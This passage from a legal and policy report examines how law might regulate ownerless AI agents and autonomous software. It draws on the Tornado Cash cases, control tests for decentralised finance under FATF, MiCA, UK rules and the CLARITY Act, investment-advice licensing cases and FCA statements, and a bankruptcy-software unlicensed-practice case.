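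Storm asked Failla to overturn the conviction. Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* explains that she must decide whether a rational jury could have found every element of the crime proved beyond reasonable doubt, and that defendants rarely win on this test. Prosecutors want to retry him for money laundering and sanctions violations. Failla heard argument in April 2026, and in late August she moved the retrial to 26 April 2027 but had not yet ruled on the acquittal motion, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026).

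The case is hard mainly because nobody held the customers' money. When a mixer does hold it, the court only has to find out who the operator is. Bitcoin Fog, an older mixer, took custody of its customers' bitcoin, and Roman Sterlingov denied running it. A federal appeals court has upheld his conviction, finding the forensic evidence linking him to the service reliable enough, as Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports.

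### The objection that this punishes writing code

Storm's supporters say he is being punished for publishing software. The DeFi Education Fund told the court that if the conviction stands, the government will have "unlimited power" to prosecute developers whose code other people misuse, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*. US courts treat computer code as speech in some circumstances, so the case raises First Amendment questions. In practice, almost any privacy tool will attract some criminals, and a developer who cannot see or stop individual users cannot keep them out.

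Prosecutors reply that they charged Storm with running a business. Failla accepted this when she refused to dismiss the case, and reasoned that the Constitution does not protect using code to carry out a crime merely because code can also express ideas. Two weeks after the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, then the acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime. He said the department would not bring new charges like the one on which Storm was convicted against developers of truly decentralised software who have no custody or control of users' assets. Congress is considering exemptions for developers.

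The reply is convincing about the website. Storm could have closed it or checked who was using it, and every day he chose to do neither. The reply is much weaker for the pools. He could not affect them after 2020, so blaming him for what passed through them after that means blaming him for having written and released them. The verdict does not show how much weight the jurors gave to the website and how much to the pools. At the April hearing the two sides still disagreed about what the website did. Amanda Tuminelli, who runs the DeFi Education Fund, complained of "misrepresentations about how a UI functions" (the UI, or user interface, is the website), according to Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*.

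In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Pertsev to five years and four months for money laundering, and he appealed. He had argued that nobody could stop the pools. The judges answered that if he had wanted a way to act against abuse, he should have built one. They treated giving up control as part of the offence, whereas Willett had treated it as a defence against sanctions.

### What carries over to AI agents

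For an ownerless AI agent, these cases do not strongly support the conclusion that ownership is useless for regulating autonomous software, or that regulating human conduct will fill the gap.

Under Willett's test, software can be property even if nobody owns it, as long as somebody could. A vending machine whose owner has vanished is still property, and a passer-by can still unplug it. Most AI agents are in the same position, because the companies that supply their servers and models can cut them off. Only the parts of an agent that sit in immutable smart contracts would not count as property. For the rest, the Treasury would still have to meet the Act's other requirements. It would have to show that a foreign national had an interest in the agent, which is difficult if nobody has one, or that the agent was itself an entity, a question Willett left undecided.

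Willett's treatment of services could matter more. If a service requires human effort, an AI agent that manages a customer's savings does not provide one, and a licensing law that applies to anyone who provides a "service" might not cover it. A court need not go that far, because Willett was interpreting a list of kinds of property in a sanctions regulation. He also relied on the fact that the pools did nothing until a user prompted them, and an agent that looks for customers and decides what to offer them is harder to describe as a tool.

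The prosecution of Storm worked, to the extent that it did, because he was alive, lived in the United States, ran the website and, according to the jury, knew where some of the money came from. Such a prosecution, like the aiding and abetting charge that Commissioner Mersinger preferred in the Ooki case, suits a person who deliberately releases a harmful agent, but not an owner who has died or lost track of one. The reasoning in the Dutch case could also apply to someone who released an agent without any means of stopping it, even if they did nothing afterwards, but it still requires a living defendant.

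### The five questions applied to Tornado Cash

1. The sanctions duty began when OFAC put a name on a list. The criminal charge against Storm depended on a function, transmitting money for the public, together with knowledge that some of it came from crime.
2. Under the sanctions, everyone who might deal with Tornado Cash had to stop. Under the criminal law, the developers were answerable as individuals.
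3. The Treasury reached American companies and users easily, and the Lazarus Group hardly at all. Prosecutors brought Storm to trial, but Semenov remained beyond their reach.
4. Companies could comply by refusing to deal with the listed addresses. Storm could have closed or policed the website, but neither he nor the DAO could change the pools.
5. No remedy stopped the pools. Pressure on the companies around them made the service harder to use until the court struck down the listing, and the threat of prison may deter developers from building another one.

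## Rules written for financial services that have no operator

In the Ooki DAO and Tornado Cash cases, regulators had to stretch older laws to cover services that the drafters had not foreseen. Other rule-makers have written rules for such services, and most have settled on a control test. Whoever controls the service must comply, and the rule does not apply if nobody does. The rule-makers disagree about how much power counts as control.

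These services are usually called decentralised finance, or DeFi. They offer trading, lending and similar business through smart contracts instead of a bank or broker. FATF's *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance (DeFi)* (2026) puts customer deposits in DeFi at about $87 billion in May 2026, and DeFi's share of the cryptocurrency market at 4 to 6 per cent.

### The international test: control or sufficient influence

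The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets anti-money-laundering standards that its members and many other countries commit to putting into their own law. Its standards on cryptocurrency are role-based, covering anyone who exchanges, transfers or safeguards it for other people as a business. Countries must license or register these businesses and make them check their customers.

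Under FATF's 2021 guidance on applying this definition to DeFi, a program cannot be a regulated business, but a person with "control or sufficient influence" over the service can be, even if the service is marketed as decentralised. Regulators may ask who profits from the service and who can set or change its parameters, such as fees. FinCEN's 2019 guidance, by contrast, could apply to the program itself.

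The 2026 report gives regulators a longer list of signs of control. The clearest is a power to upgrade or pause the smart contracts. According to FATF, however, an emergency stop function that a service openly keeps to protect customers from hackers "may or may not" amount to control, while a secret or one-person power often does.

A DAO's votes need closer study because it may have thousands of members while fewer than 1 per cent of the wallets hold most of the voting power. Low turnout can let a few people decide everything, small holders may delegate their votes to large ones, and one person may spread tokens across wallets that look unrelated. FATF also warns that a company may transfer its service to a DAO in name only, and uses Ooki DAO as its example.

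Profit is a more awkward test because someone can profit from a service without being able to change it. FATF defines a controller as someone who can influence the service "and/or" derives significant economic benefit from it. The definition excludes ordinary token holders who only share in widely distributed gains, but read literally, it includes a person who collects most of the fees from an immutable contract. That person could be fined but could not make the contract check its customers.

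The report sorts services into three groups:

- Services with controllers whom regulators can identify. Countries should always regulate these.
- Services that somebody controls, but whose controllers regulators cannot identify. The standards apply, but if every reasonable effort to find the controllers fails, countries should treat the service in practice as unregulated.
- "Truly decentralised" services, which nobody controls. The standards do not apply.

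For the last two groups, FATF recommends working through regulated businesses connected to the service. Some issuers of stablecoins (tokens whose value tracks a currency such as the dollar) can freeze their coins, and exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money can check who is cashing out. FATF expects the exchanges' checks to become less effective as more people spend cryptocurrency directly.

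Few countries have applied the test. Of the 142 that answered FATF's 2026 survey, 132 had identified no DeFi service on their territory that met it. Four had licensing or registration requirements for such services, and two had licensed or registered one. Only one reported taking enforcement action, according to 21 Analytics (2026), a vendor of compliance software. This is partly reasonable, since DeFi activity is concentrated in North America and Europe, and countries with little of it have other priorities. But FATF found that central control frequently persists in services that claim to have none, so many services probably have controllers that regulators haven't identified.

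Japan is considering a simpler approach. A working group of its financial regulator suggested in December 2025 that firms whose apps connect Japanese residents to decentralised exchanges may need to explain the risks and check their customers. Writing and releasing the exchange software might stay outside the current law. A regulator can find an app's operator without first determining who controls the smart contracts behind it.

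### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), which has applied in full since the end of 2024, requires firms that provide cryptocurrency services to obtain authorisation. According to a recital, part of the explanatory text before the binding articles, decentralised finance (DeFi) services provided "in a fully decentralised manner without any intermediary" fall outside MiCA. If only part of a service is decentralised, the people who provide or control it remain covered.

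No article defines "fully decentralised", and the recital does not make clear whether the term covers a service with immutable contracts and a company-run website, or one with no company but a DAO that can change the fees. National regulators have to decide case by case. A recital also has less legal force than an article, so a firm that relies on this one takes a risk.

A service covered by MiCA may be unable to comply, because only a legal person, or an undertaking whose legal form protects outsiders equally well, can be authorised. The provider also needs an office in the EU and at least one director who lives there. MiCA therefore has a role-based trigger but entity-based requirements for compliance. An unregistered DAO that controls a trading service has to form a company or stop providing the service.

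The legislators knew they had left the matter open, and asked the European Commission to assess whether regulating DeFi was necessary and feasible. The EU's banking and securities authorities contributed a joint report in January 2025, which described DeFi as a niche, at about 4 per cent of the global cryptocurrency market. In France, a working group set up by the two financial regulators reported a month later on certifying smart contracts. One of the group's ideas, according to FATF, is to build controls against money laundering into the code, such as a regularly updated list of forbidden addresses. But whoever updated the list would have some control over the service.

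The UK also uses a control test. In a policy note published with its draft cryptoasset law in April 2025, the Treasury explained that a truly decentralised service would not need authorisation, because nobody would be carrying it on as a business. The Financial Conduct Authority would judge in each case whether some person had enough control to need authorisation. The new regime is due to start in October 2027.

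### The United States: a stalled bill

The most detailed draft rules are in the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act (CLARITY Act), which is not law. The House of Representatives passed a version by 294 votes to 134 in July 2025 (COIN360, 2026). On 15 September 2026 the Senate voted 49 to 50 on taking up its own version, short of the 60 votes needed (Stablecoin Insider, *Thune Files Cloture on CLARITY Act, Setting Up September 15 Vote*, 2026). The bill dies if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027. In mid-November, Daodu (*Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, 2026) thought it was unlikely to pass in time and that the incoming Democratic majority would probably write its own bill.

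Congress has enacted two narrower measures. In April 2025 it overturned a tax rule that would have made the operators of some DeFi websites report their customers' trades. In July 2025 it passed the GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins. The Act's rules for "digital asset service providers" exempt people who only develop blockchain software or supply funds to a trading pool. The Act also requires stablecoin issuers to be able to freeze or destroy coins when lawfully ordered to, which makes one of the choke points that FATF recommends a legal duty in the United States.

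The CLARITY Act would go much further. An early draft of its rules for commodity trading, the Senate Agriculture Committee's *Digital Commodity Intermediaries Act*, defines a DeFi trading protocol as one that executes trades by a "predetermined and nondiscretionary" automated rule and doesn't require customers to hand their assets to anyone else. A service loses this status if one person, or a group acting together by agreement, has power over it. The September text defines that as power to "control or materially alter the functionality, operation, or rules" of the protocol, and would require a service that fails the test to register with the CFTC, according to The Block's *Senate Republicans unveil revised crypto bill ahead of key Clarity Act vote* (2026).

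Because a DeFi protocol's trades must be nondiscretionary, an exchange where an AI agent set prices using its own judgement would probably not qualify, and so would not be exempt. But if nobody controlled the agent, nobody would be there to register.

The bill would also treat a DAO very differently from how Judge Orrick treated Ooki DAO. Under the July 2026 text of the U.S. Senate's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act*, a "decentralized governance system" is not a person or a group acting in concert, and its participants count as separate persons unless they have agreed to exercise control jointly. A vote by thousands of token holders would therefore not make them a single controller under the bill, even if the vote could rewrite the code. Ooki DAO would have gained little from this, because the DeFi provisions in the September text cover only spot and cash trades, and Ooki DAO offered leveraged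 ones.

The bill would also keep federal and state securities laws from applying to people merely because they write software or process blockchain transactions. Another part would keep developers who cannot move customers' money from being treated as money transmitters. In the House version, the CFTC would keep its powers against fraud and manipulation over the exempt activities, according to Law360's *Congress Crypto Movement Could Bring CFTC Clarity At Last*.

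The National Sheriffs' Association's *NSA Letter to Senate on CLARITY Act* (2026) objected that the exemptions were broad enough for criminals to exploit. The bill already partly addressed this by putting duties on related businesses. According to the U.S. Senate's *Section-by-Section Digital Asset Market Clarity Act* (2026), a regulated firm that sends customers' trades to a DeFi protocol would have to manage money-laundering risks, and the Treasury would publish guidance on sanctions and money laundering for American-run websites.

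### One trading service under each rule

Suppose a service called Quayside lets people swap one cryptocurrency for another through smart contracts, at prices set by a formula. Holders of its voting tokens can vote to change the fees or the code. The founder holds 15 per cent of the tokens, and holders of only 25 per cent usually vote, so the founder normally casts 60 per cent of the votes and wins. Any three of the five engineers who hold an emergency stop key can pause trading for two days. The founder's company runs the website, which openly describes this power.

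Under the FATF test, the founder is very likely a controller, because low turnout makes 15 per cent of the tokens an effective majority. The company is probably covered too, because FATF includes anyone who actively facilitates the service through a website. The engineers might not be, because their power is public, limited and meant for emergencies.

MiCA probably covers Quayside too, because the key, the votes and the company's website all make it hard to call the service fully decentralised. It is less clear who needs the authorisation, and the company is the only candidate that could readily get one. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority would probably regard the founder, the company or both as having enough control.

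The CLARITY Act could give the opposite answer on both the votes and the key. The founder wins only because others do not vote, and might argue that this is not authority to change the protocol. The DAO does not count as a group. The engineers, however, act together by agreement and can halt all trading, and the U.S. Senate summary lists the ability to "alter or censor protocol operations" among the signs that a protocol is not decentralised. The bill excuses limited emergency measures that no single actor dominates, but the summary mentions this when discussing the status of tokens, so it is uncertain whether the same leniency would extend to trading services.

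Now suppose the founder makes the contracts immutable and the engineers destroy their key. The votes no longer decide anything, and the contracts fall outside all four sets of rules. The company may still have duties because of the website. If it closes the website too, experienced users can keep trading through the contracts, and no one connected with Quayside owes any duty for what happens there.

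### Does the exemption reward giving up control?

These rules encourage people to give up control, as the Tornado Cash ruling did for sanctions. Each power that Quayside's people surrender brings them closer to having no duties, even if that power protected customers. In April 2026 thieves took about $292 million from KelpDAO, a DeFi service. Some $75 million was frozen before it could be laundered, but only because somebody still had the power to freeze it. The US bill could strengthen the incentive, because a developer whose publication of the software is protected, and who then gives up control, might have no duties before or after the release.

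There is still a respectable case for giving up control, because keys can be stolen and votes can be captured. In the same month, according to FATF, hackers linked to North Korea tricked people at Drift Protocol, a trading service, into approving transactions in advance, and took $285 million in about twelve minutes. Attackers also sometimes borrow enough tokens to win a vote and then send themselves the money. An immutable contract has no keys to steal, but nobody can fix its flaws.

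Giving up control also has disadvantages, since the founder of Quayside could no longer repair the code, raise the fees or respond to a competitor, and most businesses want to do all three. FATF's evidence suggests that many founders prefer to keep control and deny having it. The denial has usually been enough to avoid regulation, as 132 countries reported that they had found no one to regulate. Better enforcement would make the denial ineffective, but it would also give founders who want to avoid regulation more reason to actually give up control.

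One way to weaken the incentive is to impose duties before control ends. FATF suggests that countries consider mandatory audits for services that handle large sums, and its standards already require anyone they cover to assess the risks before launch. Legislators could go further and forbid making a financial service immutable until it has passed such an audit. This would still require a known person at release, and it would do little about dangers that appear years later. Legislators could instead accept that some services will have no duty-bearer and regulate their suppliers and customers, as FATF and the American drafters do.

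### The five questions applied to these rules

1. The trigger is a function, such as exchanging cryptocurrency for other people. The duty disappears if nobody controls the service.
2. The duty-bearer is whoever controls the service. FATF adds people who run its website and, on a literal reading, those who merely profit from it.
3. Regulators can reach controllers only after identifying them, which few countries have managed.
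4. People with the power to change a service can usually comply. A person who only collects its fees may not be able to, and an unregistered DAO cannot obtain a licence under MiCA.
5. Licensing works where there is a controller. Otherwise the remedies fall on stablecoin issuers, exchanges and websites, and trading between users who need none of these continues.

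## Unlicensed financial advice by software, from trading programs to AI agents

Under the rules for decentralised finance, a regulator starts by looking for somebody who controls the service. With financial advice, the first question is whether software that recommends or makes investments does anything that needs a licence. If it doesn't, an agent without an owner breaks no licensing law. US courts considered this question in cases about newsletters and trading programs long before AI agents existed. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) set out its position on AI agents in November 2026.

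### Lowe's newsletters

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 generally requires investment advisers to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of shares and bonds. An adviser is anyone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation, "either directly or through publications or writings". The Act makes an exception for publishers of any "bona fide" newspaper or financial publication "of general and regular circulation".

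In 1981 the SEC revoked the registration of Christopher Lowe's advisory company and barred him from working with any adviser, after courts had convicted him of several offences, including taking a client's money and tampering with evidence to hide a fraud. He kept selling newsletters that recommended particular shares, the main one to between 3,000 and 19,000 subscribers, and the SEC sued to stop him.

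The U.S. Supreme Court's *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) allowed Lowe to continue publishing his newsletters. Justice John Paul Stevens accepted that they met the basic definition of advice, but held that they also met both conditions of the exception. "Bona fide" meant genuine, so a publication had to contain disinterested commentary and not promote shares in which the publisher had a stake. Because the phrase described the publication, Lowe's criminal record was irrelevant. "General and regular" meant that the newsletters were on sale to the public and that Lowe did not time them to events in the market. They qualified even though he had published only eight issues in 15 months of a newsletter he advertised as twice-monthly.

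Stevens based this reading on the Act's history. Congress had wanted to regulate people who tailor their advice to a client's portfolio and needs, and it knew that licensing the press would raise First Amendment problems. His reading let the court avoid the constitutional question. Three justices, led by Byron White, would have decided it. White thought that Lowe was an adviser under the Act but that the Constitution protected his newsletters.

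The SEC had already used its strongest entity-based power by revoking the company's registration, but that could only stop Lowe from doing what required registration. He remained free to publish the same recommendations to everyone. He did not contest a ban on running a telephone line for subscribers who wanted personal advice.

### Vartuli's trading program

The Commodity Exchange Act, which the CFTC enforces, defines a "commodity trading advisor" as someone who, for compensation or profit, advises others on trading futures, including through electronic media. These advisors must normally register.

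Anthony Vartuli owned AVCO Financial Corp., which began selling a trading system called Recurrence in 1989. The first two versions were books and the last three were computer programs, at prices of up to $4,500. A customer installed the program, bought a live feed of futures prices from another company, and waited for the screen to show a signal to buy or sell Swiss francs (or yen, in the last version). The customer then called a broker to place the order. AVCO advertised that the system had turned $10,000 into $544,704 but did not disclose that the trades were simulated. Customers lost substantial sums, and AVCO's sales passed $4 million.

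The CFTC sued for fraud and for failure to register. All the charges depended on whether AVCO was an advisor, except for one fraud charge brought under a ban on cheating people in connection with futures trades, which applies to "any person". In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Anthony Vartuli* (2000), Judge Robert Sack, writing for the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, held that AVCO had advised its customers through the program.

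The Commodity Exchange Act also has an exception for publishers whose data is "of general and regular dissemination", but it adds the condition that their advice be "solely incidental" to their business. AVCO met neither requirement. Recurrence gave a signal only when the market reached certain conditions, so its advice was timed to the market, and selling that advice was AVCO's main business. Sack took the point about timing from the Fifth Circuit's *R & W Technical Services Ltd. v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2000), a case about nearly identical software. That court had upheld the seller's liability but sent the $2.375 million penalty back for reconsideration.

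Vartuli argued that *Lowe* limited the duty to personalised advice. Sack also doubted that AVCO's advice was personal, since the company knew nothing about each customer's finances. But *Lowe* had interpreted an exception in a different statute, and Sack found nothing in the Commodity Exchange Act that limited its definition to personal advice.

That left the constitutional question that Stevens had avoided. If Recurrence was speech, a duty to register before selling it was a prior restraint, which US courts very rarely allow. Sack held that the program, as AVCO sold it, was not protected speech. The advertisements told customers to "follow the signals with no second-guessing" and promised they would have nothing to interpret. The words on the screen therefore worked like a command to a machine, and Sack thought it made no difference that a person, rather than a circuit, passed the command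 on to the market.

Sack told the trial judge to limit the ban on unregistered activity to systems for automatic trading, because some customers probably used Recurrence only as a source of information, and for them its output might well have been protected speech. He also warned that courts should examine each kind of instruction with care, since doctors and restaurant customers give instructions too. The third judge on the panel agreed with the outcome but thought the court should not have addressed the constitutional questions.

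### What the two tests mean for AI

The two cases came out differently partly because the statutes are worded differently. Lowe would probably have counted as a commodity trading advisor if he had written about futures, because advice was his whole business, and he would have needed the First Amendment to win. If Recurrence had covered shares, Vartuli could have relied more on its signals being impersonal, but their timing would still have counted against him.

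A chatbot that asks about a customer's salary, debts and retirement plans before it recommends a fund gives the kind of tailored advice that the Advisers Act still covers after *Lowe*. An agent that then buys the fund goes further than Recurrence, which needed a person to call the broker. The agent's operator would have a weak claim that the order to buy was speech. The company behind an ordinary chatbot would have a stronger claim that its chatbot's answers were speech, especially if it told customers to weigh them for themselves.

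*Vartuli* also contrasts with *Van Loon*, in which Judge Willett found that a service requires human effort. No human at AVCO composed the signals that customers saw, but the court still treated the company as an advisor. A role-based law can therefore cover a function that software performs, as long as the court can attribute the function to somebody. Both US definitions require a person who gives advice for compensation or profit. If an agent collects fees in its own wallet on behalf of nobody, it performs the function, but there is no person to meet that requirement.

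Recurrence shows a second limit, because AVCO sold it on disk and customers ran it on their own computers. The judgment could stop Vartuli from selling more copies and make him surrender his profits, which the trial court put at $701,534, but anyone who already had a copy and a price feed could keep following the program's signals.

### Registered robo-advisers

US regulators have had an easier time with robo-advisers, online services that choose and manage a portfolio based on a customer's answers to a questionnaire about income, goals and tolerance for losses. This is personalised advice, so the company must register as an investment adviser and put its clients' interests first, as a human adviser must. In 2017 guidance, SEC staff told robo-advisers to explain how their algorithms work and what risks they carry, to ask enough questions to give suitable advice, and to test their code.

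A company that uses software to advise clients is responsible for what the software does. In 2018 the SEC fined Wealthfront $250,000 over false statements about a tax strategy that its software ran for clients. In 2022 three Charles Schwab companies agreed to pay $187 million to settle charges that they had misled robo-advice clients about why their portfolios held so much cash. The SEC did not need a new theory of responsibility in either case, because it could act against a registered company with money, records and managers.

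### The UK position on AI agents

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, addresses technology companies and social media platforms as well as authorised financial firms. It came shortly after a joint statement on AI agents by the country's digital regulators. According to Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, the FCA advises companies to assess what their agents actually do, and names five activities that may require authorisation:

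- payment services
- financial promotions
- "authorised information services", probably meaning the account information services that gather a customer's bank data in one place
- credit broking or intermediation
- financial advice

A company that performs a regulated function needs authorisation even if it calls itself a technology provider, because Parliament sets the boundary of regulation. The FCA has said that it can intervene against unauthorised services and will if necessary.

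Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, draws the line where an agent stops giving information and starts acting, for example by moving money or arranging a loan. This is a good rule of thumb, but it is too lenient on agents that only talk. An agent can provide financial advice or financial promotions without making a transaction, and both are on the list of activities that may need a licence.

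A product can also come to need authorisation after launch. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an application that at first only presents financial information and later gains functions that bring it within the regulatory perimeter. If an app that compares savings rates gained the ability to move a customer's money to the best account, its developer would have to reassess whether it needs authorisation. This is harder to assess for a general-purpose agent with a web browser, which might arrange a loan for a user although nobody designed it for lending.

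A business's role determines whether the FCA regulates it. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review commissioned by the FCA's board, explains that a business comes within the perimeter if it carries on a specified activity in relation to a specified product "by way of business", meaning continuously and for commercial purposes. The FCA can regulate the activity whether a bank, a technology firm "or even a dentist" performs it. But the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 prohibits a "person" from carrying on a regulated activity without authorisation. A company can be a person under the Act and can hold the authorisation, unlike a doctor's licence, which only a human can hold. Software cannot be a person under the Act or hold the authorisation.

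### Duties of authorised firms and their managers

Once authorised, a firm owes further duties because of its status. These duties are the entity-based half of the UK regime. The Consumer Duty requires the firm to avoid causing foreseeable harm to customers, give them the information they need and support their financial objectives. Under the Senior Managers Regime, named individuals are responsible for particular parts of the business and must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches there. The FCA can fine or ban them personally.

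Albu reports that these responsibilities stay with the firm and its senior managers whether the firm builds or buys an AI system. The firm must show that it understands how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and what controls it needs, both in real time and under stress. A bank cannot shift its duties to the model's developer by contract, though it may be able to recover some of its losses that way.

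The FCA also told firms to prepare for customers who send agents to deal with them. Firms should work out how to tell when they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. They should consider whether to accept payments that an agent orders or that come from a digital wallet an agent controls, and what liability they would take on. In separate guidance for consumers, according to Business Quarter, the FCA describes several ways to give an agent authority, including approving each transaction and setting limits within which it can act alone.

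For ownerless agents, these questions are the most important part of the FCA's statement. An ownerless agent has no customer whose consent a bank could check. If banks required that consent, the agent would lose access to ordinary payments without any regulator having to find an owner. The FCA has asked firms to think about this but has not told them to refuse such agents. A refusal also would not affect an agent that deals only in cryptocurrency.

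### The Mills Review and the search for a responsible party

Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, published his review on 6 July 2026. It places AI systems on a five-level spectrum according to the human's role. A person uses AI as a tool at the first level, works alongside it at the second, and decides after receiving its recommendations at the third. At the fourth, AI prepares actions for a person to approve. At the fifth, AI acts continuously within agreed limits while a person observes.

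Mills found that the Senior Managers Regime works well at the first three levels. At the last two, he thought the regulator might struggle to identify a "de facto responsible party" for an AI system's decisions, because models may be too opaque for a manager to follow and their behaviour can drift after the firm has approved them. He thought better testing tools or more transparent models might help, and that clearer guidance on "reasonable steps" would give managers the confidence to use more autonomous systems. None of the firms that responded wanted to change the regime's model of accountability.

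This problem is milder than the one an ownerless agent poses. An authorised firm always has a named manager whom the FCA can question, even if nobody at the firm really controlled the decision. Blaming that manager may not be fair or useful, but an ownerless agent has no such manager at all. Mills did not analyse that case, though he wrote that full autonomy seems unlikely to fit well within the current framework.

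He was more worried about the regulatory perimeter. People already ask general-purpose chatbots about pensions, mortgages and debt, and the answers can be more personal than anything short of full regulated advice, which only about 9 per cent of UK consumers use. Authorised firms told him they could not offer similar help without meeting rules that do not apply to the chatbot companies. In his survey, about 26 per cent of people trusted tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice.

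Mills recommended that the FCA start a review of these tools within three to six months. He also suggested that it consider asking the government for wider powers over "critical third parties", the suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. The Treasury can already designate such suppliers, and the financial regulators then oversee the services they provide to the sector. These powers are entity-based, but they currently cover only systemic risks, so they would not help a customer who received bad advice from one agent.

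The FCA has responded cautiously. When the review came out, its chair, Ashley Alder, praised the regulator's existing approach, which relies on the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime. In October the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, said in a speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026), that the regulator was working six of the seven recommendations into its current programme. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that she asked chatbot companies for clear disclaimers and promised work on a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability. She gave no deadline for either. The FCA also published examples of good practice, which added no new requirements.

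David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the examples do little to clarify what the FCA expects. Another law firm, A&O Shearman, expected in its *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) that the Senior Managers Regime would stay as it is, with some clarification for autonomous AI. The FCA's restraint is defensible while most firms keep a person in charge of decisions, since detailed rules could soon be out of date. But it leaves a manager at Mills's fifth level guessing what a reasonable step would be.

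There is also some tension between the FCA's statements. EconoTimes reports that the FCA considers general-purpose chatbots outside its remit, but that a tool built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it. That distinction depends on what the tool is for, whereas in its November statement the FCA tells companies to look at what their agents do. The two positions are consistent if a general-purpose assistant needs authorisation once it starts arranging loans or payments. They are harder to reconcile when the assistant only talks, because it may still use a person's details to recommend them a pension, as a specialised tool would. Many users do not notice the boundary. In a July survey of younger people who invested or were thinking of it, 44 per cent wrongly believed that regulation covered AI-generated financial information.

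### Enforcement against trading bots

The CFTC's *Division of Enforcement* records that it announced ten settled cases in May 2000 against websites that had fraudulently promoted trading systems and advice, and four more that September. A CFTC order from the same year concerned Trendy, a company that sold access to five computer-run trading systems and sent subscribers their signals each night by fax or email. Neither the company nor its two principals had registered. Trendy and AVCO both supplied working systems that told people what to trade, even if the advice was poor.

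In two SEC cases from 2025, by contrast, AI was mainly part of the sales pitch. In April the SEC sued Ramil Palafox, the founder of PGI Global, alleging he had raised about $198 million from investors and taken more than $57 million of it for himself. He had promised profits from cryptocurrency and foreign exchange trading and advertised an AI-powered trading platform, but the SEC said he paid earlier investors with later investors' money. He pleaded guilty to criminal charges that September. In December the SEC sued three supposed cryptocurrency trading platforms and four "investment clubs", alleging they had taken at least $14 million from small investors. The clubs drew people into group chats with tips that supposedly came from AI, then sent them to platforms where, according to the SEC, no trading took place.

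Neither case required anyone to decide when software is an adviser, because lying to investors is illegal with or without a licence. The cases are therefore little guide to how regulators would treat an AI agent that really does give advice. The hard case would be an unregistered agent that advises competently and makes no false claims, because a regulator would have to rely on the failure to register alone. In *Vartuli* the First Amendment did not protect AVCO's misleading advertisements, but the registration charge was harder, because the court had to decide whether the program itself was speech.

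### The five questions applied to software advice

1. The trigger is a function. In the United States it is advising others for compensation, with exceptions for publishers that differ between shares and futures. In the UK it is any regulated activity that someone carries on by way of business.
2. The duty-bearer is the business that sells or runs the software. In an authorised UK firm, a named senior manager also answers for it.
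3. Regulators can reach a company with an office and customers. AVCO went bankrupt and did not defend the case, but the CFTC still had Vartuli. Operators of fake platforms are harder to find, and an agent that nobody sells or runs has no equivalent of Vartuli.
4. A company that runs an agent on its own servers can change it or apply for authorisation. A seller of copies can only stop selling, and an ownerless agent cannot apply for anything.
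5. Injunctions, fines and the surrender of profits work against sellers. Against an ownerless agent, the most promising tool in the UK regime is a bank's refusal to take its payments.

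## Chatbots that give legal and medical advice without a licence

A company can be an authorised investment adviser, but US states license lawyers and doctors as individuals, who must earn a degree, pass examinations and satisfy a board about their character. A company that runs legal or medical software therefore usually cannot hold the licence itself, though it can put a licensed person in charge of the work. If the software works without one, the company can comply only by ending the service.

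The rule against unlicensed practice is role-based, but it contains no standard that a chatbot could meet. The duties to be competent, keep confidences and put the client first mostly come with the licence. US officials have responded by accusing companies of practising a profession without a licence or of lying about what their software can do.

### The bankruptcy website that practised law

In January 2002 Jayson Reynoso, a Californian about to file for bankruptcy, paid $219 for 60 days' use of a website called the Ziinet Bankruptcy Engine. Henry Ihejirika, who was not a lawyer, owned the site through his business, Frankfort Digital Services. The site described its software as "an expert system" that "knows the law", and included a "Bankruptcy Vault" of supposed loopholes, such as ways to hide a bankruptcy from credit bureaus.

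Reynoso typed in his debts, income and property, and the program produced a complete set of court forms. It chose which of his property to claim as exempt (out of his creditors' reach) and cited a section of California law that he had not selected. In the space for naming anyone who had helped to prepare the forms, it printed "Not Applicable", and it added a statement that he had done everything himself. The trustee handling his bankruptcy noticed mistakes, questioned him and learned about the website.

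Federal law regulates "bankruptcy petition preparers", people other than lawyers who prepare court documents for a fee. They need no licence, but they must put their name and address on each document and may not use the word "legal" in their advertising. Frankfort argued that it had only made a program, which its customers used to prepare their own forms. Writing for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, Fletcher (2007) rejected this argument in *In Re Jayson Reynoso*. The software had reworded Reynoso's answers and determined where they belonged, rather than simply copying them into boxes. Reynoso had supplied data and printed the result, as the customer of a human preparer would.

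Judge Fletcher then held that Frankfort had practised law. California courts let non-lawyers type up forms but not give legal advice. Frankfort had promised help like that of a "top-notch bankruptcy lawyer", and its program had picked the exemptions, which requires legal judgement. Fletcher thought it made no difference that the personal advice was automated. She based the ruling on these features together and took no position on whether "software alone" could practise law.

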